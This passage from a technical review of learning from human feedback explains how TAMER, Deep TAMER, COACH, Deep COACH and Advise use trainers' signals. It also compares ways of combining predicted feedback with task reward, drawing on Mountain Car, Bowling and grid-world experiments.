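Suppose two steps share the credit for a signal of +1 equally, and the current predictions for them are 2 and 0. TAMER changes neither prediction, because their average already matches the signal. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the signal separately, so it lowers the first and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues thought this reflected what a teacher means more faithfully, since a signal is about particular actions rather than their average.

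Finally, Deep TAMER stores every signal with the steps it might refer to, whereas TAMER uses each signal once and discards it. Deep TAMER updates the network immediately after each new signal, and every ten time steps it also updates the network on a sample of stored signals. Signals came about once in 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network received about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

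Nine people trained agents this way. Each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average. By the end it had also passed a professional game tester's score, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER on the same images learned nothing useful in the same time.

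These results are striking for 15 minutes' work, but they come from one game and nine people. Warnell and colleagues introduced the network, the encoder, the loss and the store together, so the comparison with TAMER doesn't show how much each one contributed. They justify the new loss in particular only by intuition.

They did test the delay distribution separately. Their standard setting treated all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. Eight trainers instead used a distribution concentrated on short delays, which Knox and Stone had given as an example, and their agents learned less well. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The short-delay distribution gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the standard setting gives them about half.

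The window has to be chosen for each task. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds in a method that adds feedback to imitation learning. The success rates were 69%, 71% and 76%, but this order could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviations were above 40 percentage points and each setting had only five training runs.

### Stronger rivals and more trainers

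Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling partly because reinforcement learning was bad at it. Agents that learned from the game's score alone were reaching 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training. Newer agents play it excellently without a teacher. *Agent57* (2020) reports an average of 251 for the agent of that name, compared with 161 for an average human player, and the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) averaged 262 after 200 million frames. But 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed, so the reason to use a teacher is now to save time, as it was in Tetris.

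In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) tested a version of Deep TAMER with a much larger group of trainers: 50 people, each of whom guided an agent through three games. The original method predicts the feedback for every available action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as a direction. So the researchers added a second network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted feedback. They compared the result with two modern reinforcement learning algorithms given the same training time.

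In a simplified bowling game, five minutes of feedback put agents ahead of those trained on the task reward. Among the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, the lead averaged ten points. Ten minutes of feedback also produced faster learning than the task reward did when the agent had to find a treasure in a maze, but feedback gave no advantage when it had to catch a moving opponent there. The pattern was similar across all 50 trainers. These results suggest that the early success was not peculiar to nine people in one laboratory, and that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. They are not a strict replication, since the bowling agent made one decision per roll instead of twenty a second.

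In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared the same version of Deep TAMER with their own agent, which learned from both the trainer's feedback and the task reward. The two did about equally well at bowling, but on the maze tasks their agent's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher on average across 50 trainers. Its trainers also gave continuous feedback by moving a mouse instead of pressing keys. The gap therefore shows only that relying on predicted feedback alone can hurt performance when a task reward is available, not that predicting feedback is a mistake.

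### What the predictor inherits from the teacher

The six Bowling agents that outplayed their trainers still relied on the trainers' judgement of what made a good throw. They played better because the trainers could recognise a good throw but not reliably produce one, and because the agents could act faster. A TAMER agent never receives the task reward, so nothing in its training can correct a teacher's mistaken judgement. If a trainer had believed that the edge of the lane was the best place to aim, the agent would have learned to aim there.

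People often praise agents too much. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an earlier Tetris study in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that played terribly. In their own study, they asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm and varied the face on the robot's screen. People gave 2.65 positive signals for every negative one when the face was cute and 1.71 when it was plain, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

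They then trained TAMER agents in a small grid game. When two-thirds of the signals were positive, the agent's return never rose above −18. Too much praise can trap even a short-sighted agent. If the teacher praises a step right in one square and a step left in the next, each step has the highest predicted feedback in its square, so the agent moves back and forth between the two. Eggers and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly turning some of the praise into disapproval once a teacher had praised too many bad moves. Their program used the task reward to decide which moves were bad, so this fix depends on information that TAMER was designed to do without. Even with the fix, the agent's return stayed below zero for all ten episodes.

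### Judgements about states nobody has judged

A Tetris board has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, so almost every prediction concerns a position the teacher has never seen. Knox and Stone's 2008 agent described each placement by the changes it made to the 22 board features, and it predicted feedback as a weighted sum of those changes. After each signal it adjusted every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × change in that feature

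Suppose all the weights are zero and the step size is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that raises column three by two rows and leaves a hole under it. The teacher, who dislikes holes, presses minus. The error is −1, so the weight for holes falls to −0.1, and the weight for column three falls to −0.2 because that feature changed twice as much.

Leaving other features aside, the agent now predicts −0.4 for a harmless placement that raises column three by two rows, and only −0.1 for one that makes a hole somewhere else, so it will choose the hole. The teacher's judgement was correct, but the predictor generalised wrongly from it. More feedback will usually correct the error, provided the agent visits the right positions while the teacher is still watching. A designer can't simply remove the sharing of weights that causes this error, because it also lets nine people teach Tetris in three games.

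Nexi's predictor was more cautious. It estimated feedback from the most similar situations the trainer had already judged, and shrank each judgement towards zero as its distance from the current situation grew. At a distance equal to the full observed range of one feature, a judgement counted for half. Knox and colleagues did this to stop a few early punishments from ruling out an action everywhere. In an unfamiliar state, the prediction is close to neutral, which is safer than confident disapproval but gives the agent little help in choosing an action.

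### How praise can undo training

The wheeled robot that drove away after a single encouraging press was a TurtleBot. MacGlashan and colleagues set up this situation to explain a fault they kept seeing. The robot used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. Its trainer, one of the researchers, gave signals of +1, +4 or −1 on a game controller. The delay window ran from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so each press was spread over about 18 decisions, and rapid presses added up to a large signal.

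Suppose many quick presses for staying still in front of the ball have raised the prediction for staying to 5, and training with the cylinder has raised the prediction for driving forward to 3. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stays, and the trainer presses +1 once. TAMER treats this press as a label of 1 for staying, so the error is −4. If the update removes 60% of the error, the prediction for staying drops to 2.6, below the 3 for driving forward, and the robot drives forward.

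Any teacher whose praise weakens as the agent improves will produce negative prediction errors even though the signal is positive, and the earlier experiments with virtual dogs suggest that many teachers do this. The fault also appeared when nobody was trying to provoke it. The robot tended to forget old behaviour as it learned new behaviour, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback. It never learned to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because training with the cylinder erased part of what it had learned about the ball. The same trainer taught it this task and four others with COACH, which changes the policy directly, so that any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the action.

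MacGlashan and colleagues give no counts of successes and failures for these sessions, and they used the older TAMER with its weighted sum. Deep TAMER's store might soften the effect, since the network would keep training on the earlier, stronger signals for staying still. But because the store also preserves the teacher's old standards, the agent may keep doing what satisfied the teacher in the first minute. *Pref-GUIDE* handles changing standards by comparing signals only with others from the same short stretch of training. A weak positive signal late in the session then counts as approval if the signals around it were weaker, however strong the early praise was.

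## Changing the policy directly from feedback

An agent can also learn from signed feedback without a feedback predictor. COACH changes the probability of an action as soon as the teacher responds to it. Advise, which is meant for agents that also receive a task reward, counts the pluses and minuses for each action and uses the counts to calculate how likely the action is to be right.

### The teacher as critic

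COACH is short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two learned parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected, which amounts to estimating the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and put the teacher's feedback in its place:

new θ = θ + α × f × ∇log π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the step size, and f is the feedback. The last term is the change in θ that would most increase the probability of the action the agent just took. A positive f moves θ in that direction, a negative f moves it in the opposite direction, and silence (f = 0) leaves it unchanged.

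Suppose the agent on the five-by-five grid is three moves from the goal and considers only two actions, up and left. A single parameter θ sets the probability of going up, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The last term is then 1 − p after a step up and −p after a step left. Let θ start at 0, so that p is 0.5, and let α be 1. The agent steps up and the teacher presses plus:

new θ = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The probability of going up rises to 0.62. If the agent had stepped left and received a minus, θ would also have risen by 0.5. A weak plus of 0.25 for the step up would have raised the probability to 0.53. In TAMER, by contrast, weak praise can lower an action's value.

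A confident agent is harder to change. If it goes up with probability 0.99 and the teacher presses minus, θ falls by only 0.01. The teacher would need to press minus roughly a hundred times to make the two moves equally likely again.

### Praise that fades by itself

In this square, stepping up has an action value of 0.81 and stepping left about 0.66. The advantage of each move depends on how often the agent already goes up:

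| Probability of going up | Advantage of up | Advantage of left | Average size of feedback per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.077 | −0.077 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | −0.139 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | −0.152 | 0.003 |

A teacher who reports these advantages praises the step up less and less, because it has become the agent's normal behaviour. A step left gets stronger disapproval than before, but the agent now takes it only once in a hundred visits. By then the average amount of feedback has fallen by 96%, without a designer having to plan the decline as annealing requires.

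This withdraws only the teacher. COACH has no guidance weight to reduce, and everything the teacher has taught, including any mistakes, stays in θ.

### What convergence requires of the teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a local optimum of the expected return if the average feedback for each action equals its action value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. Feedback that matches the advantage meets this condition because the advantage is the action value minus the state value. Feedback that matches the action value also meets it, with zero subtracted. The shared amount doesn't change the average policy update. If the teacher on the grid added 1 to every signal, the extra push would be p × (1 − p) from steps up and (1 − p) × (−p) from steps left, which cancel.

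A person can only approximate such feedback. To report an advantage exactly, a teacher would need the agent's action probabilities in the current state and in the states it might reach next, and would have to revise every judgement as the agent learned. A teacher who watches a few runs can only estimate those probabilities. A plus key also fails to convey the size of the advantage, since it records 1 whether the advantage is 0.08 or 0.008. Getting the signs right may be enough on a small grid with separate parameters for each square, but when many states share parameters, an exaggerated signal in one state can change behaviour in another.

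### Delays, traces and the TurtleBot

The real-time version of COACH deals with late signals in two ways. It applies each signal to the action the agent took a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total that lets the signal affect still older actions by smaller amounts. At every step, the agent multiplies the trace e by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the latest direction:

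new e = λ × e + ∇log π(s, a)

new θ = θ + α × f × e

For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For signals of +1 and −1 they used a λ of 0.95, so an action one second older than the latest one in the trace counted for about a fifth as much. For signals of +4 they used a λ of 0.9999, so an action two minutes older still counted for about 70% as much. The teacher could therefore correct a single movement with −1 or approve a whole sequence with +4.

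The researchers first compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an eight-by-five grid, with a program supplying the feedback and 99 runs for each combination. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER's median run came close after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs failed to improve in 100 episodes, which is consistent with the difficulty Shah and colleagues found. When the feedback marked moves as right or wrong, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was only the task's own sparse reward, COACH did badly until the researchers gave it a longer trace. This test used a simplified TAMER that added each signal to a running total instead of learning to predict it, so the full algorithm may not fail in the same way.

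One of the co-authors then used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. Three of them were simple reactions to a pink ball:

- **Push–pull:** drive to the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.

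TAMER learned all three of these but failed at the two behaviours that the teacher built from earlier lessons. In "alternate", the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, it was supposed to travel back and forth between them. In "cylinder navigation", the teacher trained the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and gave it a +4 when it arrived. The COACH robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

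TAMER could hardly have learned from the lure, because its credit window reached back less than a second. A longer window might have helped, so this failure is weak evidence about what feedback means. The failure at "alternate" is stronger evidence, because it came from TAMER's tendency to forget. But the teacher knew how COACH worked, and deliberately faded praise and gave bigger signals for bigger improvements. The robot's version of COACH also changed the action preferences directly instead of through the policy gradient. This passed on the teacher's preferences faster, but the convergence argument does not cover it.

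### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-built image features. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a neural network whose only input was images from the game Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, their Deep COACH used a pretrained, frozen encoder, in this case trained on 10,000 images from random play. The teacher's feedback trained only two small layers on top.

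Deep COACH also stores and reuses feedback. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with the teacher's approval or disapproval, and the network learns from 16 windows at a time. Because the policy has changed since the teacher responded, the algorithm multiplies each action's contribution by its current probability divided by its probability at the time. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, it counts for a fifth as much. This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but the stored feedback still reflects the teacher's old standards, as it does in Deep TAMER.

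The last change addresses overconfidence. Arumugam and colleagues noticed that the original COACH sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice. They added a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities nearly equal, so that a few presses could change which action ranked first. The agent always took the top-ranked action, because a teacher can't easily judge behaviour that keeps switching at random.

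Two of the authors acted as teachers. In one task the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Deep COACH learned both in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a hundred signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On patrol it kept stopping, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always recovered from them. The original COACH, given the same encoder, failed at both tasks.

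The teachers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and they had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task. This fits the interpretation of feedback as advantage, but feedback to Deep TAMER also fell over time, and these teachers knew the theory. The experiment was small, with five runs of the first task and three of the second.

### Advise: counting right and wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, which treats each press as a label that may be wrong. The teacher's consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received m pluses and n minuses. If the action is right, the probability of those labels in that order is C^m × (1 − C)^n. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)^m × C^n. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

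P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = m − n is the surplus of pluses over minuses. With C = 0.8 and a surplus of 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Five pluses and two minuses give the same answer as three pluses alone.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that only one action in each state is right. The probability that an action is right is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ, so with C = 0.8 each additional approval multiplies the action's weight by four. If up has three more approvals than disapprovals and the other three moves have no labels, the weights are 64, 1, 1 and 1, and the probability that up is right is 64/67, or about 0.955.

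The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a state has only two actions, "up" and "left". The agent's experience of the task reward gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the labels give them 0.985 and 0.015. The products are 0.197 and 0.012, so the agent goes up with probability 0.94. Griffith and colleagues got the agent's own probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and uses them to calculate how likely each action is to be the best.

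They tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. One of its rivals was action biasing, which adds weighted feedback to the action values when the agent chooses a move. In these results, 0 is what the agent earned without a teacher over 300 episodes, and 1 is the most it could have earned:

| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, action biasing | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, action biasing |
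|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Labels 10% of moves, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Labels half of moves, 80% right | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Labels every move, 55% right | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Advise usually performed best, and a nearly random teacher reduced its performance only slightly. But the researchers gave Advise the true value of C, while they tuned action biasing for the perfect teacher and kept those settings throughout. When they tried other settings, the best strength for action biasing depended on how reliable the teacher was. They also enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states without retuning anything. Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference.

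### Can the task reward overrule wrong labels?

Suppose the teacher mistakenly gives "left" three pluses and then stops giving feedback. With C fixed at 0.8, the labels favour left by 64 to 1. The agent will prefer up only once its own experience puts the probability that up is better above 98.5%. Bayesian Q-learning can reach that level because its probabilities can approach certainty as experience accumulates, so the agent eventually overcomes a limited number of wrong labels.

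This is not true of every learner. Zhang and colleagues describe Advise with an agent that follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is a fixed "temperature". With action values of 0.81 for up and 0.66 for the alternative, and a temperature of 0.1, the odds in favour of up never exceed about 4.7 to 1, however long the agent practises, so one wrong label leaves up barely ahead and a second puts it permanently behind.

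A teacher who stays and repeats the same mistake is a bigger problem. Advise treats errors as independent slips by a teacher who knows the right answer, so ten pluses for the same wrong move count as million-to-one evidence that the move is right. The agent also follows the labels, so it rarely tries the better move and gathers little evidence in its favour.

Estimating a teacher's consistency, C, during training gives the task reward another way to override the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) estimates C from the agreement between each teacher's labels and the agent's own estimate of the best action. For eight simulated teachers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged to the true values. Even a teacher who is usually wrong becomes useful, because at C = 0.2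 the agent treats approval as evidence against an action.

Fixing C at the wrong value can make an agent learn badly. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fixed C at 0.8 when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and their agents did badly. Agents that estimated C did well in every case, although agents given the true value did better. But Griffith and colleagues had found that assuming a C of 1.0 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time sped up learning. Overrating a teacher may therefore be harmless in small games, but only if the teacher is good. Other learners can be more sensitive to small drops in accuracy. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), advice that was right 95% of the time worked about as well as perfect advice, but at 80% the agent did little better than one learning alone.

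None of this solves the problem of a teacher who is reliable in most states but always wrong in one. Yamagata and colleagues average C over all the states the agent visits, so such a teacher keeps a high C, and the agent trusts the wrong feedback as much as the rest. They suggest estimating C separately for groups of states. The simulated teachers in these Advise experiments made errors at random, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with a person who has a mistaken belief.

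### When to do without a predictor

The main consideration is how long the teacher can stay. COACH needs a person until there is nothing left to teach, and *Pref-GUIDE* notes that real-time methods typically assume continuous involvement. If the teacher leaves halfway, a COACH agent keeps its current policy but receives no further instruction, whereas a feedback predictor can keep supplying signals. Poole and Lee recommend modelling feedback when collecting it continually would be too expensive.

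COACH is the better choice for short sessions with an attentive teacher, especially one who builds up a behaviour in stages and raises the standard along the way. Such a teacher can undo TAMER's training. Advise adapts slowly because a move that received ten pluses early on needs ten minuses to return to neutral.

Advise suits small tasks in which moves are clearly right or wrong and the agent also has a task reward to learn from. It keeps a separate count for every action in every state, which is useless if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice. To handle unfamiliar states, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, trained a neural network to generalise from the labels. In simulation, it matched or beat the alternatives on average. Unlike the original, their version of Advise predicts feedback, so it can generalise wrongly from a correct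 label, as TAMER can.

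## Combining predicted feedback with the task reward

A TAMER agent takes whichever action its feedback predictor, Ĥ, ranks highest, so it cannot discover that the teacher was wrong. When the task has its own reward, the agent can learn action values from that reward and use Ĥ only as guidance. The designer has to decide where in the learning algorithm to use Ĥ.

Most experiments on this question use Sarsa. After each move, Sarsa adjusts one action value towards the task reward plus the discounted value of the agent's next move:

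new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the step size, r is the task reward, and a′ is the action the agent chooses in the next state, s′. A variant, Sarsa(λ), also applies part of each correction to earlier actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, and occasionally a random one. A designer can therefore add Ĥ to the reward, to the action values in the update, or to the action values when the agent chooses an action.

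### Four formulas and one square

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, gave names to four methods. In each of them, the guidance weight β sets how much Ĥ counts:

- Reward shaping replaces the task reward with R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a).
- Q augmentation replaces every action value, in the update as well as the choice, with Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a).
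- Action biasing uses the sum Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a) only to choose an action. The update uses Q alone.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability min(β, 1), and otherwise lets the reinforcement learner choose as usual.

Suppose the grid agent is three moves from the goal and considers only up and left. It once reached the goal after wandering left, so it currently overrates that move. The teacher has gone but left a predictor, and β is 0.5:

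| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Q, learned from the task reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ĥ, predicted feedback | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Q + 0.5 × Ĥ | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. A step up earns no task reward and leads to a square where the agent will go up again, a move with a Q of 0.5 and an Ĥ of 0.6. Leaving random moves aside, the four methods do the following:

| Method | Move the agent picks now | New Q for up, after a step up |
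|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Left | 0.325 |
| Reward shaping | Left | 0.525 |
| Q augmentation | Up | 0.26 |
| Action biasing | Up | 0.325 |
| Control sharing | Up half the time, otherwise left | 0.325 |

Reward shaping does not change the agent's choice on this visit, because Ĥ does not affect the action values until the agent steps left and receives the penalty of 0.25. If the next move after a step left has a Q of 0.4, the value of left falls from 0.4 to 0.255 and then to about 0.18, so the agent goes up on its third visit. After that, the value of up rises faster than the task reward justifies.

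Action biasing and control sharing immediately change which action the agent chooses, without changing its learning update. If Ĥ's prediction for up were only slightly higher than for the other actions, an agent using action biasing would choose based on its own experience, while one using control sharing would still go up half the time. Control sharing uses only the ranking of the actions, so multiplying every prediction by ten would not affect it.

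Q augmentation needs more care because its update moves the sum Q + βĤ towards the correct action value, so Q learns only the difference between that value and βĤ. The correct values here are about 0.81 for up and 0.66 for left. With β fixed and enough practice, Q would settle near 0.41 for up and 0.91 for left, and the sums would be right. But if the designer then switched Ĥ off, the agent's values would favour left, the wrong move. Knox and Stone annealed β in the other three methods but kept it constant in this one.

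### Eight methods on one hill

All four methods come from a larger set that Knox and Stone compared in 2010. They tested the methods on Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 per time step, using a Sarsa(λ) learner whose action values were weighted sums of features describing position and velocity. They took two predictors from their earlier study with 19 trainers, the best one and one that had performed near the middle of the group, and kept both fixed during the experiment.

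Besides the four methods above, Knox and Stone tried four that did less well:

- They gave Ĥ to the learner as one more input feature. The agent did worse than Sarsa alone, probably because every adjustment to that feature's weight changed the action values everywhere at once.
- They trained Q to match a multiple of Ĥ before practice began, using 100,000 random pairs of states and actions. This helped a little, but the agent did not consistently beat the best version of Sarsa.
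- They added an extra action, "do what TAMER would do", with a favourable starting value. It helped with the best trainer's predictor and did serious harm with the typical one.
- They gave each state a score equal to its highest predicted feedback, and paid the agent a bonus for increases in the score, as in potential-based shaping. This had hardly any effect.

The last failure suggests that teachers' signals carry information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. Knox and Stone added that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use such information about states.

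Each method had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes at each of several settings. The reported results are from the setting with the highest total reward, and are compared with Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone. A method could succeed by earning more reward over all 500 episodes or by performing better in the last 100.

Reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing all beat Sarsa on both measures, with both predictors, provided the action values started low. They also beat both TAMER agents in the last 100 episodes. Over the full run, only action biasing and control sharing earned more than the best trainer's TAMER agent, which had the advantage of starting out competent. Action biasing earned significantly more than control sharing over the full run, though they performed about equally well at the end.

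Knox and Stone let Sarsa continue for 1,000 episodes, but almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead. The guidance had improved the agents' final policies as well as the speed of learning.

Knox and Stone noticed that methods that altered the learner at the outset did badly, while methods that gently influenced it with a shrinking weight, including reward shaping, did well. At this stage they did not single out the choice of action as the key.

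### Why high starting values work against the teacher

A reinforcement learner needs a value for each action before it has tried any. Knox and Stone used two sets of starting values and tuned the learner's other settings separately for each. The optimistic set gave every action a value of 0, which no policy can achieve because each step gives a reward of −1. The pessimistic set gave every action a value of about −120, close to a good policy's total reward.

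Sarsa on its own did better over 500 episodes with the optimistic values. These values are an easy way to make an agent explore. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than 0, so the untried actions look better, and the agent tries them all.

When a teacher guides the agent, the same mechanism lowers the estimated value of the recommended action. Suppose Ĥ favours pushing right at the bottom of the valley. As the agent pushes right, the value of that action falls below 0, while the other two stay at 0 because Ĥ steers the agent away from them. The longer the agent follows the advice, the further the value of pushing right falls below the others. As β shrinks, the agent turns to the actions it has been avoiding, and it has to take them to learn that their values are too high.

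Starting the values at −120 reverses the effect when the advice is good. If the car reaches the top in 100 steps, the values of the recommended pushes rise towards −100 while the others stay at −120, so the agent keeps preferring the recommended pushes after the guidance is withdrawn. If the advice is bad and the climb takes 300 steps, the values of the recommended pushes fall below −120 and the agent tries something else. Almost all of the eight methods did better with the pessimistic starting values. Knox and Stone compared the methods with optimistic Sarsa, the stronger baseline.

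The initial action values also affected the ranking. With optimistic values, only reward shaping consistently outperformed Sarsa, plausibly because it adds the predicted feedback to the action values and partly offsets their decline. Methods that affect only action selection don't change that decline. Knox and Stone used pessimistic values in their later experiments, so the case for action biasing and control sharing applies to learners that start with pessimistic values.

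### A second task and many weights

The 2010 study used only one task and reported each method at its best setting, which a designer with a new task would not know. In 2012, Knox and Stone repeated the Mountain Car experiment with a revised version of TAMER and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up. One of the authors trained the predictor for cart pole. The runs lasted 500 episodes in Mountain Car and 150 in cart pole.

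They set a stricter test this time. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and also at the end. At their best weights, the four methods did as follows:

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa on both measures, and TAMER at the end | Full success, but significantly behind the two above |
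| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa on both measures, and TAMER at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa |

Knox and Stone then varied the weight β over several orders of magnitude and compared how badly each method did at its worst weight, how wide its range of useful weights was, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. The ranking was the same: action biasing and control sharing together at the top, then Q augmentation, then reward shaping. Robustness to the choice of weight matters more to a designer than the scores at the best weight, since finding that weight takes many extra runs.

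They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the update. Q augmentation does both, and its results fell in between. Researchers usually recommend reward shaping as a guide to exploration, but it guides exploration only once the agent has learned action values from the altered rewards. Action biasing guides exploration immediately, and the agent still learns its values from the unaltered task reward.

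### Is the altered update to blame?

The ranking fits this explanation, but because it covers only four methods on two tasks, it could also fit others. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, looked more closely at what goes wrong by comparing action biasing with reward shaping while a person was still training the agent. Two of the authors acted as trainers. In each of 120 sessions, the trainer began after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of ordinary Sarsa and stopped ten episodes later. The influence of Ĥ then declined with time.

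Action biasing beat Sarsa at all three starting points. Reward shaping also improved the agents during training, but the performance of the reward-shaping agents collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 episodes to recover. The trainers' judgement was probably not the cause, because poor judgement should have hurt performance from the start.

Knox and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the action value into two parts. An agent that learns from the sum of two rewards is in effect learning two returns and adding them:

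Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ

Q_R is the return from the task reward, and Q_Ĥ is the return from predicted feedback. Reward shaping discounts both at the same rate. If the discount factor for feedback were zero instead, Q_Ĥ would include only the next signal, Ĥ, and the agent would choose the action with the highest Q_R + Ĥ, which is action biasing. The two methods are therefore opposite ends of a scale that runs from counting all future feedback to counting only the next signal.

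The difference can be large. On the grid, moving up earns a bonus of 0.4 when β is 0.5. Action biasing only adds 0.4 to that move's score. Under reward shaping, an agent that found a way to collect 0.4 on every step would come to expect a total of 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, although reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Knox and colleagues used no discounting in Mountain Car, so the total there has no limit. The agent needs many updates to add up future feedback, which would explain why the damage appeared late. The virtual-dog experiments suggest the same problem, since most people's feedback added up to a positive total around some loop.

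Reward shaping also causes difficulty as the weight β shrinks, because old bonuses remain in the action values until new experience replaces them. In the grid example, the extra 0.2 in the value of up would outlast the guidance. Action biasing, by contrast, has no further effect on the agent's choices once β reaches zero. Neither the 2011 nor the 2012 experiment separates the effect of these leftover bonuses from that of summing future feedback. Both effects come from the altered update, so they support the same practical conclusion.

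In the 2011 sessions, the task reward also made up for errors in some of the predictors. These predictors would have made an agent using TAMER alone loop forever from certain starting positions. Agents that used action biasing with these faulty predictors averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, compared with −98 to −104 for agents with sound ones.

### What happens when the feedback is bad

All these experiments used predictors learned from the feedback of trainers who were at least adequate. A poor trainer should do more harm when the method acts directly on the agent's choices, and two later comparisons tested this.

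When Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, they included three of Knox and Stone's methods. Action biasing scored higher on average than reward shaping in all eight combinations of game and teacher, though often by less than the spread between runs. But control sharing came last in all eight. The scores below use the same scale as the earlier table for Advise, where 0 is the result without a teacher:

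| Simulated teacher in Pac-Man | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always right | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Labels half of moves, 80% right | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Labels every move, 55% right | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |

Control sharing did so badly because of its all-or-nothing rule. Each label here raised the weight for that state and action by 1, so a single label gave the feedback full control of the choice, however unreliable the teacher was. Under action biasing, strong evidence from the task reward could still outweigh the label. The researchers also used a table of labels instead of a learned predictor, and they kept the settings that had worked best with the perfect teacher. The result shows the risk of setting control sharing's weight too high, and it weakens the claim that the two methods are equally good.

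Reward shaping had its own problems in these games. In Frogger, the agent got stuck in endless loops unless the researchers cut the bonus for a correct label from 100 to 1. In Pac-Man, it paced between neighbouring squares until the approaching ghost forced it to leave.

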